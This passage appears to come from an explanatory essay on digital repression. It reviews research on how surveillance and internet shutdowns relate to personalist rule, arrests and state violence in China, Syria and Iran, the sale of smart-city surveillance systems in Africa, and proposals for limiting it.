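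They then tested the relationship in both directions, using about 1,650 yearly observations of some 410 leaders. Last year's digital repression predicts this year's personalism, even after they account for last year's personalism, but personalism does not predict later digital repression. A one-unit rise in digital repression raises personalism by 0.04 on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1. In a model that also removes lasting differences between countries, the increase is 0.19. Because personalism persists from year to year, a lasting rise in digital repression would eventually raise it by roughly a third of a standard deviation in the first model and two thirds in the second.

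The process behind this result is unclear. The eight career items can't change while a leader is in office, so the score can rise only when a new leader arrives or when one of the other two items changes. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright warn that the item on how the government portrays its leader may overlap with propaganda and digital repression. A government that floods social media with praise for the president could raise both scores. They also say that digital repression does not appear to explain the rise of personalism in Turkey or Venezuela, perhaps because that rise came too early.

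The preprint *Digital Authoritarianism* suggests that influence may run the other way, from the type of leader to the use of digital repression. It finds that democracies generally hold back from digital repression even when they have the capacity for it, but behave much like autocracies under illiberal leaders. An illiberal leader is not necessarily a personalist one, so the two findings don't contradict each other outright. Neither shows that digital tools help a dictator take power from his party or his generals.

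### Newer data

The working paper's data end in 2017, just as digital repression was spreading faster, so its tests miss nearly all of the growth since 2016. *The global rise of digital authoritarianism*, a study of government censorship and monitoring, dates much of the increase to those years and attributes it mainly to electoral autocracies and electoral democracies.

Feldstein's (2026) *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* extends the record to 2024. It combines eight ratings, five of which Frantz and colleagues also used. It leaves out government-controlled social media platforms and adds disinformation by governments, disinformation by political parties, and arrests for what people post online. Researchers could use the index to repeat the 2020 tests on recent years, but a similar result would not be fully independent confirmation, because the ratings still come from the Digital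 Society Project. None of the ratings measures AI. Including arrests also mixes digital repression with its consequences, so a researcher using the index to test whether online monitoring leads to more arrests would be counting arrests as part of both the cause and the outcome.

Daminov (2024), in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?*, used an earlier version of Feldstein's index to study 83 non-democratic regimes between 2015 and 2021. Instead of estimating the average effect of each factor, he looked for combinations of conditions that regularly go with heavy covert repression, by which he means censorship, surveillance and disinformation. He found three:

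- a history of overt repression and widespread use of social media
- a history of overt repression and close ties to other autocracies
- a history of overt repression and little effort to justify the regime's rule by law

Widespread use of social media was neither necessary nor sufficient. North Korea and South Sudan repress heavily without it, while Singapore and Malaysia have it but fall outside the heavily repressive group. A history of overt repression appears in all three combinations. Daminov measures that history by averaging five years of Freedom House's civil liberties ratings. Those ratings also reflect limits on free expression, so the measure partly overlaps with the censorship he wants to explain. He cautions that his method finds associations but can't establish causes by itself.

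Daminov's result fits the complement argument in one respect, since digital repression is heaviest where governments already used force. But in his result the force comes first, while Frantz and colleagues found that increases in digital repression precede increases in violence. Both can be true, because Frantz and colleagues studied year-to-year changes and Daminov compared countries with different histories. A government with an experienced secret police may be quick to adopt digital tools, and then use what it learns from them to arrest and torture more people.

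## What surveillance systems in use have done

The closest test of whether surveillance helps a government find its opponents comes from China. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu compared counties whose police had a working surveillance system with counties that did not have one yet. Xu was then a doctoral candidate at Penn State and had worked with Wright, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor on their study of personalization and repression.

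### Why a better-informed ruler might spend less on his people

Xu divides a regime's opponents into radicals and moderates. Radicals strongly oppose the regime and are the most likely to organize a protest. Moderates are less hostile and more numerous, and a protest can't succeed without them. A ruler could try to buy the radicals' support, but that is expensive and they might take the money and protest anyway. Arresting them is cheaper, but because of the information problem he can't tell who they are. He therefore pays for things that everyone can use, such as welfare programs and other public goods. This doesn't win over the radicals, but it keeps enough moderates from joining in to make a large protest unlikely.

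Surveillance changes the calculation by making radicals easier to find. Xu gives the argument in words, but a made-up example shows how it works. Suppose that a protest would cost the ruler 100, that public goods generous enough to prevent it cost 40, and that a police operation against the radicals costs 10. The police find the radicals with probability *r*, and the protest goes ahead if they fail. Relying on the police then costs the ruler, on average,

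10 + 100(1 − *r*),

which is less than 40 once *r* is above 0.7. Below that point he keeps paying for public goods. Above it he arrests the radicals and saves the money, so the moderates lose benefits even though nobody arrests them. Some earlier scholars had expected rulers who knew more about public opinion to make more concessions. Xu predicts more repression instead.

The theory covers stable dictatorships that do not depend on oil or similar income. Wright and his coauthors left open how a ruler could keep self-censorship from distorting his information. Xu expects him to keep repression quiet and leave people unsure whom the police are after. But a ruler who hides his surveillance loses some of the fear that makes people police themselves, so he has to decide how much fear to give up for better information.

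### The Golden Shield in Chinese counties

China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project in 1998. The first phase gave local police population databases, a list of people to watch, software that searches websites for signs of unrest, and ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes a complaint to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras, partly through the 3111 Initiative. Facial recognition and other AI came later, so Xu mostly measured the effect of databases and ordinary cameras.

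Counties suit the test because county leaders divide a limited budget between policing and public services, and their careers depend on keeping order. Counties also got the system at different times. In 2006 the ministry honored about 40 prefectures, the level of government above the county, for completing the first phase. Xu treats the counties in those prefectures as having a working system from then on, and the counties in the other 280 or so as not yet having one. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. It removes lasting differences between counties and national changes that affected all of them, but it assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the system.

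| Outcome | Part of the project | Estimated change where the system was in place |
|---|---|---|
| Public security spending | First phase | 3.6 to 11.6 percent higher |
| Recorded political arrests | Street cameras | About 0.1 more per county per year, against an average of 0.13 |
| Hospital beds | Street cameras | 2.4 percent lower |
| Grain output | Street cameras | About 5 percent lower |
| Oil crop output | Street cameras | About 11 percent lower |
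| Welfare centers, welfare beds and school enrollment | Street cameras | No clear change |

The evidence on arrests is the strongest. Xu used a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners, with 4,531 usable detentions between 2006 and 2017. About 660 counties joined the camera program, in three waves, and past arrests did not predict which counties joined. Before the last and largest wave in 2012, arrests had followed almost the same trend in counties about to get cameras as in those that never did. The estimated effect is roughly 60 more recorded arrests a year across all the pilot counties, a large proportional increase because recorded arrests were few to begin with. The true number is probably higher, because the list contains only prisoners known to human rights groups. The effect remains when Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where political arrests are most common, are excluded.

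The result for security spending is less certain. The range in the table comes from two statistical models, and the true effect should lie between their estimates if either model is right. A third method gives 6.9 percent. But the spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase was complete, and they include the cost of fighting ordinary crime. Police departments good enough to win a ministry award may also have been good at getting money.

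After the first phase, spending on public goods such as welfare and agriculture is estimated to have grown more slowly in the counties with surveillance than in the others, but it wasn't cut. The combined shortfall, including a small and uncertain one in education, was about 60 percent larger than the extra spending on security. Xu infers that officials weren't simply short of money after paying the police. The inference is fair, but the camera program had no clear effect on welfare centers or schools. Its largest effects were on crops, an indirect measure of what a government gives its citizens. If the pilot counties were losing farmland to cities faster than the others, their harvests would have lagged for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

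The study gives good evidence that police who can track people arrest more activists, and weaker evidence that citizens lose public goods as a result. It does not measure whether protest fell. By 2017 the pilot counties and the others had similar numbers of arrests again, and Xu could not tell whether the police had already caught most dissidents or the dissidents had learned to hide. The study also covers only one part of the information problem, since a county police chief who knows the names of ten activists still doesn't know how many of their neighbors agree with them.

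### Targeted and untargeted killing in Syria

The evidence from Syria is about killings rather than arrests. The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied deaths in the civil war, when the government controlled the telephone and internet networks and sometimes cut off whole regions. In a talk on her early results, Gohdes (2014) reported that about one in four killings was targeted in provinces with full internet access, against fewer than one in ten in provinces with none. She later used machine learning to sort more than 60,000 records of killings by the regime and found the same pattern. In Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence*, she says the Syrian government has a history of using telecommunications to spy on its people.

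Her explanation is that a shutdown harms both sides. According to *Repression in the Digital Age*, abuaardvark's review of her book on Syria and Iran, opponents lose the means to organize, but the government loses a valuable source of information about them and often responds by attacking anyone who might be an opponent.

These data support the complement argument more directly than the cross-national violence scores do, because they separate targeted from indiscriminate killing. But the improvement was limited, since about three in four killings were not targeted even with full internet access. Some of the difference may also come from the fighting itself. Syria's government tended to cut the internet where it was fighting rebels, and shelling a rebel town kills people indiscriminately whether or not the army can read their messages.

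### China's Health Code and the protests of 2022

During the Covid-19 pandemic, China gave each resident a color-coded status on a phone app. Green let people move about, while yellow or red could keep them out of public places or confine them at home. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how the system marked healthy people red without a clear explanation or a workable appeal, a nationwide example of the false-alarm problem. Local officials could also abuse the system. When rural banks in Henan province froze deposits in 2022, officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest.

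In the short run this effectively kept particular people at home, but it also gave people across the country the same grievance. That October a protester hung banners attacking the surveillance state on Beijing's Sitong Bridge, and in November demonstrators in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for. On December 7 the government announced the largest relaxation of its Covid rules since the pandemic began. It later detained or pressured some of the protesters.

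Anastasopoulos and Lian blame the surveillance system for much of this anger, though lockdowns would have been unpopular even without an app. The protests are better evidence of the limits of surveillance, because people in several cities managed to protest at about the same time even though China's government had more data on its citizens than almost any other. It is unclear from the public record whether the government didn't see the protests coming or saw them coming and failed to act in time.

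Carrozza and colleagues add that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in acts of dissent in China as surveillance has grown. Many of these protests concern unpaid wages, seized land or pollution, and censoring complaints about these problems doesn't solve them. Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge that there might have been even more protest without surveillance. Xu's county study can better address that possibility because it compares places that had the system with places that did not.

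### Iran's cameras and the killings of January 2026

After the protests that followed Mahsa Amini's death in police custody in September 2022, Iran's government installed AI-equipped street cameras to detect women not wearing the compulsory headscarf. UN investigators condemned the authorities' online and app-based repression in a report covered in Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025). Anastasopoulos and Lian write that women still continued to defy the dress code in public.

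A much larger uprising began on December 28, 2025, over an economic crisis, and spread to all 31 provinces. *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026), by the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, is the fullest official account of its first weeks. President Masoud Pezeshkian at first spoke of listening to the protesters, but security forces had reportedly killed at least 28 people by January 3. On the evening of January 8 the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. According to credible reports, the killing escalated soon afterward, as millions of people took to the streets. Witnesses in Tehran and two nearby cities saw security forces fire into crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns.

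Nobody has established the number of dead. On January 21 an Iranian state foundation announced 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces. A human rights organization that the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran considers credible estimated more than 7,000, including up to 6,500 protesters and at least 219 children. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand", but they give no source for this much higher figure.

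The UN mission's March findings were preliminary. In September it concluded that the crackdown involved crimes against humanity, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found that security forces killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces", according to UN News' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

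The government installed the cameras to catch women without headscarves, not to predict an uprising over living costs, so their failure to prevent this is weaker evidence against surveillance than it seems. The backgrounds of the people involved are more informative. The UN Special Rapporteur on Iran received allegations of abuse in January and February from both established activists and people with no history of activism. If many of the protesters were also new to politics, a watch list of known dissidents would have missed them, much as Kuran's theory of hidden discontent predicts.

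Iran is strong evidence that surveillance will not make mass violence obsolete. Xu suggested, as a question for later research, that surveillance would let dictators stop protests early, which would reduce both their need for violence and their dependence on the armed forces. It may do so in ordinary years, and no one knows how many earlier protests Iran's surveillance prevented. But once millions of people were in the streets, the government fell back on the Revolutionary Guard, the Basij militia and police special units, and its survival depended on their willingness to shoot.

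That fits the cross-national finding that digital repression and violence rise together. It also suggests that governments use different methods at different stages, watching and arresting individuals while a movement is small and killing indiscriminately if it grows anyway. Afterward they can go back to arresting individuals. The UN mission refers to tens of thousands of people detained in connection with the protests.

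The shutdown also fits Gohdes's account. The CPH Tech Policy Brief on her book reports that nationwide internet disruptions are associated with more state repression worldwide. But the order of events in Iran does not prove that the government killed indiscriminately because it had lost information. It may have cut communications to stop protesters from organizing and to hide a massacre it already intended. On January 9, Iran's National Security Council reportedly told the security forces to crack down "without any restraint", which suggests that the violence was deliberate rather than a mistake about whom to target.

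### The trade in surveillance systems

Many governments can buy parts of a Golden Shield, which few could build themselves. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues gave Uganda as an example in 2020. According to reports from 2019, its government was using Huawei's technology to hack its opponents' social media accounts and messages, and Israeli and Italian firms had also sold it surveillance software. Israeli companies had supplied spying tools to Angola, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Nicaragua, and American firms had exported facial recognition to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Officials from autocracies across Africa had gone to China for training in "cyberspace management".

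The trade has since grown. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research center, and the African Digital Rights Network published a study of "smart city" surveillance in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. It found that the 11 governments had spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and systems that track cars. Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) explains that the real total is higher, because such spending is often secret, two of the countries had no figures and the other nine had incomplete ones. Bencherif, in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, puts Nigeria's share at more than $470 million.

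Chinese companies and banks supplied or financed much of the equipment. CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, an interview with the study's co-editor Wairagala Wakabi, describes the systems as Chinese-built. The wider market includes suppliers from other countries. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) found that five African governments were buying digital surveillance technology from companies in the United States, Britain, China, the European Union and Israel. Its $1bn total isn't comparable with the later one because it is an annual figure and covers a broader range of products.

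Governments usually justify the cameras as a way to fight crime. According to Bencherif, the 2026 study found little evidence that the cameras reduce crime, and found that they cluster where opposition parties organize and protests have taken place. This suggests a political purpose, although demonstrators tend to gather in busy city centers, where police worried about theft would also put cameras. Bencherif argues that the cameras also deter people from protesting. That is plausible, but spending figures can't confirm it.

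Democracies also buy AI surveillance systems, and part of the danger there depends on who governs next. Carrozza and colleagues note that facial recognition is difficult to remove once a government has connected it to a national ID database, so a later, more repressive government inherits it.

### Proposals for limiting digital repression

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues ended their essay with recommendations for the United States, several of them from a 2019 CNAS report. They wanted Congress to restrict exports of hardware that uses AI to identify people by face, voice or gait. They also proposed further sanctions on firms that sell surveillance tools or training to abusive regimes, and a law against investing in companies that build AI for repression, such as the Chinese facial recognition firm SenseTime. Chinese officials responsible for atrocities in Xinjiang should, they argued, be sanctioned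 under the Global Magnitsky Act, which lets the Treasury sanction foreigners involved in human rights abuses. They wanted American agencies and civil society groups to help strengthen surveillance law and support watchdog organizations in fragile democracies. They also urged the United States to lead in AI, set a good example at home and work with other democracies on a common standard for digital surveillance.

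The Treasury acted on two of these ideas fairly soon. In July 2020 it sanctioned Chen Quanguo, then the Communist Party secretary of Xinjiang, and other officials there under the Magnitsky Act, and in December 2021 it barred Americans from buying SenseTime's shares. These measures apply only to named people and one company, so they are narrower than the essay's proposals on exports and investment, which covered a whole class of hardware and a whole type of firm.

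There has been less progress on norms. Anastasopoulos and Lian wrote in April 2026 that neither the United States nor China had prioritized building a global framework against repressive uses of AI, though they call the EU's AI Act a notable step. Two months later, Carrozza and colleagues were still asking democracies to define where facial recognition is permissible.

American export limits would keep American firms out of the business but do little about the African systems, which Chinese companies build and Chinese banks help finance. Support for watchdogs and better surveillance law looks more useful there, because it applies to any equipment a government has bought, regardless of supplier. But this support depends on courts and journalists who can still challenge the government, so it can do more in Kenya or Senegal than in an established dictatorship.

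Wright later suggested two other measures in his 2025 interview with Gultasli, to protect democratic competition from leaders who build personal followings on social media. Both concern media companies, not police surveillance. He would give people property rights in their own data, so that companies would have to pay them to collect it, even if people then had to pay small fees for some services. He would also enforce competition law against firms that merge to control many sources of data. He opposed state censorship, including laws against disinformation, because governments use such laws to make dissent harder. He was tentative about his proposals, saying "I'm not going to say these solutions would work".

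Giving people ownership of their data might make surveillance harder in a democracy by leaving companies with fewer records for a future government to demand. It would do little to restrain an existing dictatorship. China's police built the Golden Shield largely on the state's own population records, and a citizen can't enforce a property right against the police in courts that the ruling party controls.
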